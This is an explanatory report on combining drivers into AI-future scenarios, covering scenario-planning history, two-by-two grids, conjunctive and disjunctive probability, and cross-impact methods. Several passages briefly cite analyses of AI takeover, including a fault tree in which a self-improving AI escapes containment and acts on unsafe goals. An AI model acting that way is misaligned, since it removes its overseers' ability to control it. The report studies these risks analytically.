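# Combining drivers into storylines about the future of AI

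## What a driver-based storyline is

Scenario building is a way of thinking about the future by writing short histories of it. A scenario builder takes several trends, such as the price of computing power or the age of the population, and describes how they might together lead to some outcome, often the breakdown of today's political or economic order. Military researchers and government planners began using the method in the 1950s, the oil company Shell brought it into business around 1970, and writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now use it to describe how the technology may change economies and states.

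Computing power keeps getting cheaper, which lowers the cost of running AI systems. Meanwhile, many workers retire, and employers who cannot fill their vacancies automate the work. Automation then spreads to jobs that people still hold. Governments raise much of their money from taxes on wages, so revenue drops just as pension costs rise. A government that can no longer borrow declares an emergency and takes control of the companies that develop the AI systems.

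This account combines five drivers: cheaper computing power, an ageing workforce, rapid automation, lost tax revenue and emergency state control. A driver is any trend or force that shapes the future under discussion, from a trend measured every month to a sudden government decision. The whole account, including its order of events, is a storyline. Four such storylines with different endings, published together, would form a scenario set. A well-known set is the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, published in 2000 by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. It contains four storylines about population, technology and the economy, and its writers declined to give any of them a probability. The British government has published a set about AI.

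Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, found more than two dozen definitions of "scenario". Some refer to a description of a future state, and others to the chain of events that leads to it. In this report, "storyline" always means the chain of events.

### Courses and links

An interaction is the effect of one driver's outcome on another driver. In the example, retirement speeds up automation, and automation cuts the state's revenue. Later outcomes can also affect earlier drivers. For instance, a state that has seized the developers may well slow the automation that cut its revenue.

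Some drivers are more certain than others. Almost everyone who will retire in the next twenty years is already at work, so ageing is close to settled. Pierre Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, an account of his years leading scenario planning at Shell, called such things predetermined elements, meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have not yet arrived. He gave the example of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, from which people downstream at Rishikesh can tell that high water will reach them within two days. Emergency state control, by contrast, would change the outcome enormously, but nobody can say with much confidence whether a government would attempt it. Planners call such a driver a critical uncertainty.

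The example also contains a regime break, a change after which past relations between drivers no longer hold. Growing output has usually meant more wages and so more tax revenue, but in the storyline output grows while revenue shrinks. An economist using a model fitted to earlier decades would miss the crisis, however good the fit. Bishop and colleagues note that the coefficients of such models can change completely once the historical relation behind them changes. Wack describes a real case at Shell, where managers assumed that demand for oil would grow faster than national income because it always had. In 1973 his planners warned them that in industrial countries it would now grow more slowly. As late as 1978, another large oil company, well respected for its analysis, published a range for future demand that turned out to be far from the actual figure for 1984.

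So a storyline contains claims about the course each driver takes and claims about how the drivers affect one another. The IPCC's definition of a scenario, which the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium's *Glossary beginning with S* reproduces, covers both in the phrase "driving forces and key relationships". An author can be right about one kind of claim and wrong about the other. For example, the population could age and automation could advance exactly as described, but the treasury could remain solvent because parliament shifted taxation from wages to company profits.

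Claims about links are usually harder to support. Anyone can plot the trend in chip prices, but there is no record of how mass automation affects emergency powers. Links are also easy to leave out. Five drivers allow twenty one-way effects between them, and the example mentions only four, which implicitly sets the other sixteen to zero.

The link between drivers depends partly on timing. Virmajoki and Laakkonen (2024), in *Scenarios of AI and Scenarios of the Society*, ask what would have followed if physicists had made the atomic bomb possible in the early 1930s, amid economic depression and rising dictatorships, instead of at the end of a world war. They do not claim to know, but they argue that different governments would have had the invention, with different reasons to use it. They conclude that scenarios of AI need to be joined to scenarios of the society that receives it. In the example,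 rapid automation would do less fiscal damage in a decade when few people are retiring.

Adding a driver or a link to a storyline can never make it more probable, because each addition is one more thing that has to come true. Drivers also cause and block one another, so multiplying their separate probabilities as if they were independent gives the wrong probability for the storyline.

### From RAND to Shell

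Herman Kahn introduced scenarios to the study of the future while he worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. The word came from the film industry, where it had meant a script. Kahn studied nuclear war, which had little history, so he used scenarios partly as artificial case histories. In the Hudson Institute's *The use of scenarios*, he describes a scenario as a "hypothetical sequence of events" and values it above all for showing how political, economic, military and psychological factors interact at once. He also warns that a scenario may do little or nothing for the possibilities it leaves out.

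Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) report in *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* that the French government and the American military took up scenario planning in the same decade. Shell took it up later. Since 1965 the company had used a planning system that looked six years ahead and, in practice, assumed more of the same. As an alternative, Wack, then at Shell's French subsidiary, built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market. He reports that combining obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting strategies. A second attempt for the whole company, with four internally consistent scenarios and full sets of numbers, also gave top management nothing to act on.

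It helped to look more closely at how the drivers interacted in particular countries. Oil companies expected Saudi Arabia to pump 20 million barrels a day by 1985. Wack's team asked what the Saudi government would do with the money and concluded that it would earn far more than it could usefully spend, and so would rather leave oil in the ground. When the team compared the main exporters, it found none that had both ample reserves and ample use for the revenue. Demand would therefore rise while the producers able to meet it had no reason to do so. In September 1972 the planners presented scenarios in which supply was disrupted around a price negotiation due in 1975, but the disruption came in the autumn of 1973.

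This is the field's founding success story, and it comes from the man who ran the department. He admits that the date was wrong and that, in the months after the 1972 presentations, no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres were acting on what they had heard. Later research has not settled how much scenario planning helps. *N-factorial scenarios* (Roth, Kiškienė and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that find benefits for organisations' resilience, as well as reviewers who call that evidence scarce.

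### Why two axes are too few

Most scenario builders now start by listing drivers, rating each one's importance and uncertainty, and keeping those that score high on both. RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, teaches this method in its foresight guide and suggests looking for drivers under six headings (demographic, economic, social-cultural, technological, environmental and political) to avoid missing a whole class of them. In the next step, as described in a worksheet in the UK Government's *Scenarios*, participants write down at least ten uncertainties, each as a line between two opposite outcomes, and sort them into two categories such as technological and social. They then vote for the most important and uncertain line in each category. The two winners become the axes of a two-by-two grid, and each square becomes a scenario. In an example from the UNDP, the United Nations' development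 agency, the axes are technology adoption and social cohesion, and the square with fast adoption and low cohesion is a world of technological elites and marginalised communities.

This works well enough with two drivers, but not with five. Even if each driver in the opening example had only two possible outcomes, there would be 32 combinations. A workshop that picked automation and state control as its axes would get four squares, each holding eight different futures. One square would contain both a bankrupt government seizing AI companies for their income and a rich one seizing them for military reasons. If the drivers had more possible outcomes, each square would group even more futures together. Bishop and colleagues calculate that five uncertainties with three outcomes each give almost 250 combinations. Roth and colleagues turned the four scenarios in a published grid on digital transformation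 into sixteen by treating the four ends of its two axes as separate yes-or-no questions.

The grid also handles links between drivers badly. In a standard handbook quoted by Roth and colleagues, Wright and Cairns advise that if one of the four squares looks implausible, the two drivers are not independent, and the team should merge them into one axis and bring in a third driver for the other. But suppose a team finds rapid automation with healthy tax revenue implausible and merges the two drivers. The team then has no further reason to ask whether a government could protect its revenue by taxing something other than wages, and the whole storyline depends on the answer.

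Practitioners know the method has problems. Ramírez and Wilkinson, in *Re-thinking the 2X2 scenario method*, found that even planners of the same school interpret the grid in markedly different ways. The method survives because it is quick and easy to picture. FoAM, a network of futures practitioners, warns in a guide that participants struggle to keep more than two dimensions in mind. Listing every combination does not solve the difficulty either, because someone still has to judge whether each one makes sense. In the digital example, four of the sixteen scenarios have a government that is both laissez-faire and proactive.

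### Forecasting, testing and persuading

A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely an event is, while a scenario describes what could happen. Kahn insisted that his scenarios were not predictive devices, and Wilkinson and Kupers (Harvard Business Review, 2013) say the same of Shell's. People nevertheless use storylines to forecast, as well as to test plans and persuade readers, and a storyline that works well for one of these purposes may be useless for another.

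Forecasting demands the most of an author, who has to describe the outcome precisely enough that others can later agree whether it occurred, set a date, attach a probability, and allow for other outcomes so that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. This precision lets people check the forecast and learn from its errors. Wack recalls that in the summer of 1981 the median of five prominent forecasters put American growth for 1982 at 2.1 per cent, but the economy shrank by 1.8 per cent. Nobody can score the IPCC's four storylines this way, because no one said how likely they were. To turn the five-driver story into a forecast, its author would have to say what counts as state control (for example, a seat on the board or soldiers in the data centre), by what year it would happen, and how likely it is.

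Testing a plan requires much less. The events must be able to happen together and be relevant to the decision, but they need not be likely. In 1973 Shell's planners were sure that an oil shock was coming, but they also wrote two "phantom" scenarios, which they regarded as illusions, in which it came 5 or 15 years late. The company used these to work out how much it would regret preparing for a shock that failed to arrive. A finance ministry could likewise use the five-driver storyline to check whether it could still pay pensions after a steep fall in wage taxes, even if it thought the seizure of AI companies very improbable. The ministry would need to consider probability only when deciding how much to spend on protection.

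The test requires a plan that somebody is willing to change. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study by Wade and others of the climate scenarios used by 24 large Australian companies. Most companies gave little detail on how they built their scenarios or what they assumed, and only some could point to a resulting change in investment or risk management.

Wack came to care most about persuasion. After the disappointing response in 1972, he stopped trying to produce a good document and set out to change how managers saw the world. One of the 1972 scenarios had already done this, although he expected nobody to believe it. Shell's managers assumed that oil supply would keep up with demand, so his team wrote out what that would take and named it the "three-miracles" scenario. Every oil province would have to yield very large reserves, although Shell's own exploration staff gave each province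 only a 30 per cent chance and thought it very unlikely that all would succeed. Producing countries would have to pump as much as their customers wanted. No war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity. Wack reports that the improbability of this story made Shell's management realise how disruptive the coming change would be, even though most of the company did not yet act on it.

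Readers can also reject a sound storyline because it seems unrealistic to them. Chermack and colleagues describe how a planning team at NASA's Johnson Space Center wrote scenarios in the mid-2000s that gave commercial spaceflight a large role. Many of the centre's leaders thought private human spaceflight was unrealistic, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the scenarios with their own. Private companies now carry NASA's astronauts into orbit. People's reaction to a storyline, whether they believe it or reject it, is evidently a poor guide to whether it is true.

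How much an author must do to persuade readers depends on what the author wants them to accept. A coherent storyline is enough to show that something could happen, but an author who claims it probably will happen has to support that claim as fully as a forecaster would, and vivid storytelling is no substitute. Writing about AI often fails to separate the two claims. *AI 2027*, a 2025 storyline about rival developers and their governments, reads as both a forecast and a warning. Some parts of a storyline also need more support than others. Someone who uses the five-driver story to argue for a tax on automation has to show that revenue from wages would collapse, but could drop the seizure of the AI companies without weakening the case.

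## How probability behaves when drivers are combined

Suppose that each of the five drivers in the example (cheaper computing power, a wave of retirements, rapid automation, lost tax revenue and emergency state control) has a 60 per cent chance of happening by some agreed date. The wave of retirements is much closer to certain, but equal figures keep the arithmetic simple. The storyline requires all five, and the probability of that could be anywhere from 0 to 60 per cent, depending on how the drivers affect one another. The storyline can therefore be unlikely even though each driver is more likely than not.

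### From one driver to five

The storyline is a conjunction, a claim that several things all happen, so it can't be more probable than any one of them. Every future in which all five drivers happen includes rapid automation, but automation can also happen when another driver fails. The storyline's probability therefore can't exceed the 60 per cent chance of rapid automation. Adding a military coup with a 20 per cent chance would lower that limit to 20 per cent, even though people often find a story more believable with the extra detail.

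To get an actual figure, the author needs conditional probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B | A), is the probability that B happens if A does. For two drivers,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A).

The chain rule extends this to any number of drivers. With C for cheaper computing, R for retirements, A for automation, T for lost tax revenue and S for state control,

P(all five) = P(C) × P(R | C) × P(A | C, R) × P(T | C, R, A) × P(S | C, R, A, T).

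The last factor is the chance of emergency control in a country where computing is cheap, many workers have retired, automation is rapid and the treasury is short of money. This chance may be far from the 60 per cent someone would estimate without knowing those conditions. The drivers can be taken in any order without changing the result, so an author can choose the order that makes the conditional probabilities easiest to judge.

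Drivers are independent if knowing the outcome of one doesn't change the probabilities of the others. Each driver's conditional probability then equals its separate probability, so the storyline has a probability of 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 7.8 per cent. Anyone who multiplies the separate probabilities is assuming independence, perhaps without realising it.

### Limits when the links are unknown

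An author may have a probability for each driver but no idea how the drivers depend on one another. Some conclusions still follow. George Boole knew the limits for two events in 1854, and Maurice Fréchet proved in 1935 that nobody can narrow them without further information. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, give the version for n events:

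max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all n) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

The conjunction rule sets the upper limit at 60 per cent, which the storyline reaches if the five drivers always happen together or not at all. The lower limit is zero because each driver fails in 40 per cent of futures, and five times 40 is 200, which is enough for every future to contain at least one failure. The storyline could therefore be impossible even though each driver is likely. If each driver had a 90 per cent chance, at least one would fail in at most half of all futures, so the storyline would have a probability of at least 50 per cent. With five drivers, the lower limit rises above zero only when their average probability is more than 80 per cent.

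Even a little knowledge about how two drivers are linked narrows the range of their joint probability. If each has a probability of 60 per cent, their joint probability is between 20 and 60 per cent. If the author is sure that one does not make the other less likely, the range is 36 to 60 per cent. If one can only make the other less likely, it is 20 to 36 per cent.

The separate probabilities are themselves uncertain. Suppose the author can say only that each of five drivers has a probability between 50 and 70 per cent. The storyline then has a probability between 3 and 17 per cent if the drivers are independent, and between 0 and 70 per cent if their dependence is unknown. An author who refines the estimate for each driver without asking how the drivers are linked is therefore reducing the smaller of the two uncertainties.

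Risk analysts make this mistake too. Iskandar (2026), in *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models*, notes that analysts very often assume independence and rarely examine that assumption. Iskandar's method holds fixed what the analyst knows about each input and varies only how probability is spread over the combinations of inputs (the five drivers have 32). In a worked example, analyses that ignored or simplified the dependence produced too narrow a range of plausible outcomes. This single illustrative model shows that the error can be large enough to matter, but not how often it occurs in practice.

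Drivers can be independent in every pair without being independent as a group. A workshop could check all ten pairs among five drivers in an afternoon and still miss a dependence among three of them. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins, a penny and a pound, and consider three statements: the penny shows heads, the pound shows heads, and both coins show the same side. Any two of these are independent, but if two are true, the third must be true as well. All three are true a quarter of the time, while multiplying their individual probabilities gives an eighth.

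*Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (Ramachandra and Natarajan, 2020) proves exact limits on the joint probability of events that are equally likely and independent in every pair. For five drivers at 60 per cent each, the probability that all five happen can be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent. It is 20 per cent if all five happen in a fifth of futures, exactly three in two fifths, and exactly two in the remaining two fifths, with every possible trio and every possible pair equally common. A team that checked all ten pairs in that case would find no link and, by multiplying the five probabilities, arrive at 7.8 per cent, less than half the true figure.

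### Common causes

A common cause is a factor that moves several drivers at once. For example, a long investment boom in AI could pay for new chip factories, which would make computing cheaper. It could also raise share prices, letting older workers retire early, and give companies the money to automate. The boom could shift income from wages to lightly taxed profits and make AI developers so important that a government might want to control them.

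Suppose the boom has a 50 per cent chance. If it comes, each driver has a 90 per cent chance, and if it does not, each has 30 per cent. Within each case the drivers are independent. Each driver's overall probability is still 60 per cent, halfway between 90 and 30, so nobody could detect the boom from the separate estimates. But the probability of the storyline is now

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ = 29.6 per cent,

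almost four times the figure under independence. Nearly all of it comes from futures with a boom, because without one the chance that all five drivers happen is only about a quarter of one per cent.

The chain rule gives the same answer and makes the mechanism easier to follow. Cheaper computing has a 60 per cent chance. If it happens, a boom is more likely to be under way, so the chance of a wave of retirements rises to 75 per cent. If both happen, the chance of automation is 84 per cent. Given all the earlier events in each case, the chance of lost revenue is then 88 per cent and the chance of state control is 89 per cent. An author who used 60 per cent at every step would be ignoring the evidence of a boom from the earlier steps.

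None of these drivers causes another. If a government subsidised computing until it became cheap, the other four would stay at 60 per cent, because the subsidy would not cause a boom. A forecaster can use a conditional probability to judge what to expect after seeing a driver happen, but not to predict what would follow if a government made it happen. Anyone using a storyline to choose policies has to know whether they have estimated a conditional probability or the effect of an intervention.

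Engineers look for common causes because safety systems can fail together. Ferson and colleagues list flooding, fire, vibration and a shared manufacturer among the reasons several components may break at once, and they cite a handbook as evidence that common-cause failures can often dominate random hardware failures. Three pumps in the same basement of a nuclear plant give no more protection against a flood there than one pump would. Storyline builders rarely have comparable failure records, so the 50, 90 and 30 per cent in the example would be guesses in a real case. Builders can still test how much the result changes when they vary those guesses.

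### Drivers that offset each other

One driver can also make another less likely. Rapid automation may alarm parliament so much that it moves taxes from wages to company profits. Suppose this reduces the chance of lost tax revenue to 40 per cent if automation is rapid. The joint probability of rapid automation and lost revenue is then 0.6 × 0.4, or 24 per cent, instead of the 36 per cent it would be if the two were independent. For lost revenue to keep its overall chance of 60 per cent, it must have a 90 per cent chance without rapid automation, perhaps because retirements erode the tax base and no crisis forces a reform. There is a 36 per cent chance of rapid automation without lost revenue, a 36 per cent chance of lost revenue without rapid automation, and a 4 per cent chance of neither.

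If the other three drivers are independent of this pair and of each other, the probability of the full storyline falls from 7.8 to 5.2 per cent. But the original storyline assumed that automation destroys revenue. If automation raised the chance of lost revenue to 80 per cent, the pair's joint probability would be 48 per cent and the storyline's 10.4 per cent. The direction of this one link changes the result by a factor of two. That direction depends on what parliament does, so it can't be inferred from trends in chip prices or employment.

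Some authors prefer to describe such a link with a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Ferson and colleagues warn that some of these values are impossible for events that either happen or do not. In their example, two events have chances of 29 and 22 per cent, and an analyst who enters a correlation of −1 into the usual formula gets a joint probability of minus 12.4 per cent. For two drivers at 60 per cent, the lowest possible correlation is about −0.67. Asking for a conditional probability is safer, because an economist can at least try to answer "how likely is lost revenue if automation is rapid?"

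### "And", "or" and "enough"

The five-driver storyline is a conjunctive model, in which the outcome requires every condition. In a disjunctive model, any one of several conditions is enough. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* gives an example of each from the debate about AI: Joseph Carlsmith treats existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI as requiring six conditions together, while Nate Soares treats it as something that any of multiple conditions could cause. For a disjunction, the limits run the other way. It is at least as probable as its likeliest part and at most as probable as the sum of its parts. If the parts are independent, the formula is

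P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − pₙ).

An outcome can be likely even when every route to it is unlikely. Suppose the five-driver storyline ends in the breakdown of constitutional government, and nine other routes lead to the same end, each also with a probability of 7.8 per cent. If the ten routes are independent, the chance that at least one leads to a breakdown is about 55 per cent. Showing that the five-driver storyline is improbable is therefore weak evidence that a breakdown is unlikely.

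The ten routes would probably share drivers, though. If all ten depend on cheaper computing power and are otherwise independent, the figure is 45 per cent, and no number of further routes of this kind could lift it above 60 per cent. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2023) raises the same difficulty. It gives a disjunctive argument that an AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. Many advantages, such as speed or mathematical ability, would each suffice, so refuting one leaves the others. But if all of them depended on, say, slow laboratory experiments, that one bottleneck would hold them all back.

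Most real outcomes involve both kinds of condition. Engineers draw them as a fault tree, with the outcome at the top and its conditions below, joined by "and" or "or". In *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, Barrett and Baum (2016) drew one for a catastrophe caused by an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. They joined six conditions by "and": such self-improvement is possible, somebody builds the initial system, containment fails, human attempts to give it safe goals fail, it does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it from acting on them. For the second condition, they included several ways a project could build the system. Adding another way makes that condition more likely, but the catastrophe still cannot be more probable than the least probable of the six. They gave no probabilities because they considered many of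 the quantities too uncertain.

Whether a model is conjunctive also depends on which outcome the author describes. If a good future requires five things to go right, any single failure produces a bad one. If each has an independent 60 per cent chance of going right, the bad future has a probability of 92.2 per cent. With a common cause like the boom, such as a competent government that makes every success more likely, that probability falls to 70.4 per cent. Ignoring dependence can therefore exaggerate a danger as well as understate it, although the charge of multiple-stage fallacy applies only to arguments that make an event look too improbable.

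Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* describes several such alternatives, including different ways for an AI to become dangerously capable and to gain autonomy. Having many routes makes prevention harder, especially if closing one opens another. For example, Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that restricting advanced AI models to governments and trusted parties may reduce some dangers but can make a concentration of power more likely. Suppose misuse by outsiders and a seizure of power by insiders each have a 20 per cent chance and cannot both happen. If restrictions cut the chance of misuse to 5 per cent but raise the chance of a seizure to 30 per cent, the total risk falls from 40 to 35 per cent. An analyst who looked only at misuse would expect it to fall to 25 per cent.

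There are also outcomes for which neither "all" nor "any" is right. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent AI with a series of smaller, connected disruptions that gradually push a society past critical thresholds. In the gradual case, it may be that no particular disruption is necessary as long as enough of them occur. Suppose any three of the five drivers would be enough to bring down a government:

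| How the drivers depend on one another | All five happen | At least three happen | At least one happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 7.8% | 68.3% | 99.0% |
| Common cause (the AI boom) | 29.6% | 57.7% | 91.6% |
| Automation and lost revenue offset each other | 5.2% | 70.0% | 99.7% |
| All happen together or not at all | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Each driver has a 60 per cent chance in every row. The common cause makes the full storyline almost four times as probable. But if three drivers are enough to bring down the government, it makes that outcome less probable, because it also creates more futures in which few or no drivers occur. An author therefore has to decide how many drivers the outcome requires before asking whether dependence makes it more or less likely. In this example, the number of drivers required matters more than the dependence. Under independence, requiring any three drivers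 instead of all five raises the probability from 7.8 to 68.3 per cent.

### An exact story and the class it stands for

A published storyline adds many details to its drivers, such as dates, names, votes in parliament and the order in which ministers resign. Each detail is one more part of the conjunction, so the exact story is bound to be extremely improbable. Suppose the five-driver storyline puts the seizure of the AI companies in March 2031, and that any of 24 months would have been equally plausible. Specifying the month lowers the storyline's probability from 7.8 to 0.3 per cent, even though the month hardly matters to the argument.

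The author presumably means the story to stand for a class of similar ones, in which the month of the seizure varies. At most one exact story in a class can come true, so their probabilities add up, and the class can be likely even though each story in it has almost no chance. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, described the trade-off between detail and plausibility in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team tried to make the scenario as plausible as its level of detail allowed, and on large questions, such as the approximate date and the role of government, they tried to choose what they thought most likely. They also forced themselves to specify the AI systems' exact goals. Lifland recalled giving that choice a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%", because any specific answer was going to be unlikely.

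So an improbable detail is a weak objection to a storyline. But answering every objection by saying that the details were only illustrations is a weak defence, because the author can then widen the class of outcomes the storyline covers after the fact until it contains whatever happened. To prevent this, the author can state in advance which parts are essential. In the five-driver story, the essential claim might be that a government takes legal control of at least one leading AI company within five years of a fall in wage-tax revenue. Readers could then argue about the probability of that claim and ignore details such as the month.

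### Why the likeliest path is untypical

An author who has to write a single storyline might choose the most likely next event at every step. The result, called the modal path, tends to describe an unusual history, even though it looks like the most cautious choice.

On AXRP, Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3 per cent chance of happening each month. It probably will not happen in any given month, so an author who always picks the most likely outcome will never include it. Although the modal path contains no such event, the chance of at least one in the 33 months from April 2025 to December 2027 is 1 − 0.97³³, or about 63 per cent, if the months are independent.

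The uneventful path is still the most probable single path, at 37 per cent. Each path with exactly one event, in a given month, has a probability of only 1.1 per cent, but there are 33 such paths, and together they also come to about 37 per cent. Paths with two or more events make up the remaining 26 per cent. Adding more kinds of event makes the uneventful path much less probable. If there were five independent kinds, say a coup, a war, a market crash, an epidemic and a major cyberattack, each with a 3 per cent chance per month, the expected number of events over the period would be about five. The uneventful path would have a probability of only 0.7 per cent but would still be more probable than any other single path.

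Choosing the likelier outcome for each of the five drivers separately makes a story too eventful. Each driver has a 60 per cent chance of happening, so the story includes all five. If the drivers are independent, this is the most probable of the 32 combinations, at 7.8 per cent, but on average only three drivers happen. When drivers are linked, the method may not even produce the most probable combination. In the offsetting pair, it gives automation with lost revenue, which has a 24 per cent chance, although automation without lost revenue has a 36 per cent chance.

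An author can avoid this by drawing events at random, in proportion to their probabilities, instead of always choosing the most likely one. For an event with a 3 per cent chance each month, the author would draw a number from 1 to 100 for each month and include the event whenever the number is 3 or lower. Storylines written this way would differ in the number and timing of drastic events, and about a third would have none. Lifland thought that his team should perhaps have sampled more such events for *AI 2027*, but he also recognized that critics could then point to any one of them and correctly say that it was very unlikely to happen.

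## Formal methods for judging how drivers affect one another

An author who draws events at random still has to decide how each event changes the chances of the others. Researchers have developed three formal methods for making these judgements. Cross-impact analysis uses probabilities, general morphological analysis uses only judgements about which outcomes can exist together, and cross-impact balances use scores for how strongly each driver affects the others. All three rely on people to judge the links. They can reveal contradictions in those judgements, but not a mistake that all the participants share.

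### Cross-impact analysis

The cross-impact method began as a game called *Future*, which Gordon (1994), in *Cross-Impact Method*, recalls designing with Olaf Helmer for Kaiser Aluminum in the mid-1960s. Each card described an event and its probability, and players rolled a twenty-sided die to decide whether the event happened. If it did, they turned the card over to find its effects, such as a 10 per cent increase in the probability of event 12.

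In 1968 Gordon and Hayward turned the game into a computer program. For each pair of events, someone had to judge whether one promoted or inhibited the other, how strongly, and with what delay. Whenever an event happened, the program updated the probability P of every event still undecided. Slightly rearranged, their formula is

P′ = P + k × S × (t − tₘ)/t × P × (1 − P).

Here k is +1 if the event that happened promotes the other and −1 if it inhibits it, S is the strength of the effect from 0 to 1, t is the length of the forecast in years, and tₘ is the year in which the event happened. Suppose emergency control has a 60 per cent chance of happening within ten years, and rapid automation promotes it with a strength of 0.5. The chance of emergency control rises to 66 per cent if automation arrives in year five, but only to 61 per cent if it arrives in year nine, because little time is left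 for it to have an effect.

Gordon and Hayward chose this curve partly for convenience. It keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but it limits how far an unlikely event's probability can rise. An event with a 20 per cent chance can never rise above 36 per cent in one step, however strong the influence. Selwyn Enzer criticised this restriction and instead used odds, the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it does not. Multiplying that event's odds by 20 raises its chance to 83 per cent.

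In the version Gordon describes, experts supply a list of events, an initial probability for each, and a conditional probability for every ordered pair. In his sample matrix, event 1 has a 25 per cent chance, which rises to 60 per cent if event 2 happens. Its odds rise from 0.33 to 1.5, a factor of 4.5. The computer picks an event at random, draws a random number to decide whether it happens, and multiplies the odds of the other events by factors that depend on the result. It repeats this until it has decided every event, then starts again, usually for many runs. The share of runs in which an event happens becomes that event's new probability.

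Users can then change an input and see what follows. In Gordon's example about the chemical industry, declining returns on conventional research have a 20 per cent chance, which rises to 29 per cent when he makes greater government intervention certain. The runs also produce whole storylines, but estimating their probabilities takes far more runs. Ten events have 1,024 possible combinations, so a thousand runs, the number Gordon and Hayward used, would average fewer than one per combination.

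The method can catch some contradictions before the computer runs, because the limits on a joint probability also limit the conditional probabilities. If one event has a 50 per cent chance and another has a 60 per cent chance, the probability of the first, given the second, has to lie between 17 and 83 per cent. An expert who answers "zero" has to change one of the estimates, and Gordon considers learning from such corrections one of the main benefits of the exercise.

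But answers within these limits can still conflict. In Gordon's sample matrix, event 2 has a 40 per cent chance, and event 1 has a 60 per cent chance if event 2 happens, which implies that both happen in 24 per cent of futures. The matrix also gives event 1 a 25 per cent chance, and event 2 a 50 per cent chance if event 1 happens, which implies that both happen in only 12.5 per cent. These figures are compatible only if the order of events matters and "if event 1 happens" means "if event 1 happens first". Two early critics of the method, Mitchell and Tydeman, found that respondents often understood the question that way.

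The initial probabilities can cause confusion too. Some analysts ask experts to judge each event as if none of the others had happened, then use a computer to add the interactions. Others ask for probabilities that already allow for the other events, and use the computer to check whether the answers are coherent. If experts have already allowed for the other events but the analyst assumes they haven't, the analysis counts the interactions twice.

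The method takes a lot of work, since ten events require 90 conditional probabilities and 40 events require 1,560. Gordon concedes that nobody has proved that people estimate conditional probabilities more accurately than ordinary ones.

### General morphological analysis

Fritz Zwicky, an astronomer at the California Institute of Technology, developed morphological analysis in the 1940s and used it to list possible designs for jet engines. Tom Ritchey, working at the Swedish Defence Research Agency from the 1990s, adapted it to policy problems and used computers to help carry it out. Scenario builders have since applied it to AI.

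Experts first list the drivers and a few possible outcomes for each. They then go through every pair of outcomes from different drivers and ask whether the two can exist together. Ritchey distinguishes pairs that are logically contradictory, such as a government that is both laissez-faire and proactive, from pairs that are implausible in practice and pairs that people reject as undesirable. Treating undesirable pairs as contradictory or implausible would remove unwelcome futures from the analysis. A computer deletes every combination of outcomes that contains a forbidden pair and displays the rest. Users can then fix one outcome, such as emergency control, and see which outcomes of the other drivers remain possible.

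The five-driver storyline, with two outcomes per driver, has 40 pairs of outcomes to check. If the workshop decides that rapid automation cannot occur while computing is expensive, it can discard 8 of the 32 combinations. The method saves work in larger problems, since ten drivers with three outcomes each have 59,049 combinations but only 405 pairs of outcomes.

The answers don't include probabilities or the direction of influence. A workshop may agree that rapid automation and lost tax revenue can exist together without deciding whether one causes the other. It may also keep a combination that could last only a few months. For example, a country can have fast AI progress and heavy state control in the same year, even if the control will soon slow the progress.

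### Cross-impact balances

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed cross-impact balances in 2001 and published the method in 2006. Critics of cross-impact analysis had objected to using rough expert judgements in complex quantitative calculations, and his method requires less from experts. Experts list the drivers and their possible outcomes, then score, usually from −3 to +3, how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders each outcome of the other drivers.

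To test a combination, an analyst adds up the scores that each outcome receives from the other outcomes in it. The combination is consistent, or stable, if no driver has an alternative outcome with a higher total. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) illustrates this with five acquaintances who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which gives 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. Two of the acquaintances, Tom and Ray, share an opinion in both, although neither influences the other directly.

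The same calculation works for a small storyline about AI developers and a government. The scores below are invented:

| Source of the influence | Fast capability | Slow capability | High job loss | Low job loss | Heavy control | Light control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast capability | – | – | +2 | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| Slow capability | – | – | −2 | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| High job loss | 0 | 0 | – | – | +2 | −2 |
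| Low job loss | 0 | 0 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Heavy control | −2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Light control | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Foreign rivalry (added later) | +3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Leave out foreign rivalry for now, and consider fast capability, high job loss and heavy control. High job loss receives +2 from fast capability, while low job loss receives −2, so high job loss fits. Heavy control receives +1 from fast capability and +2 from high job loss, for a total of +3, so it fits as well. But heavy control gives fast capability −2 and slow capability +2. Capability therefore does not fit, and the combination is not stable. Repeating the test for all eight combinations gives this result:

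| Capability, job loss, control | Drivers that do not fit | With foreign rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, high, heavy | Capability | None |
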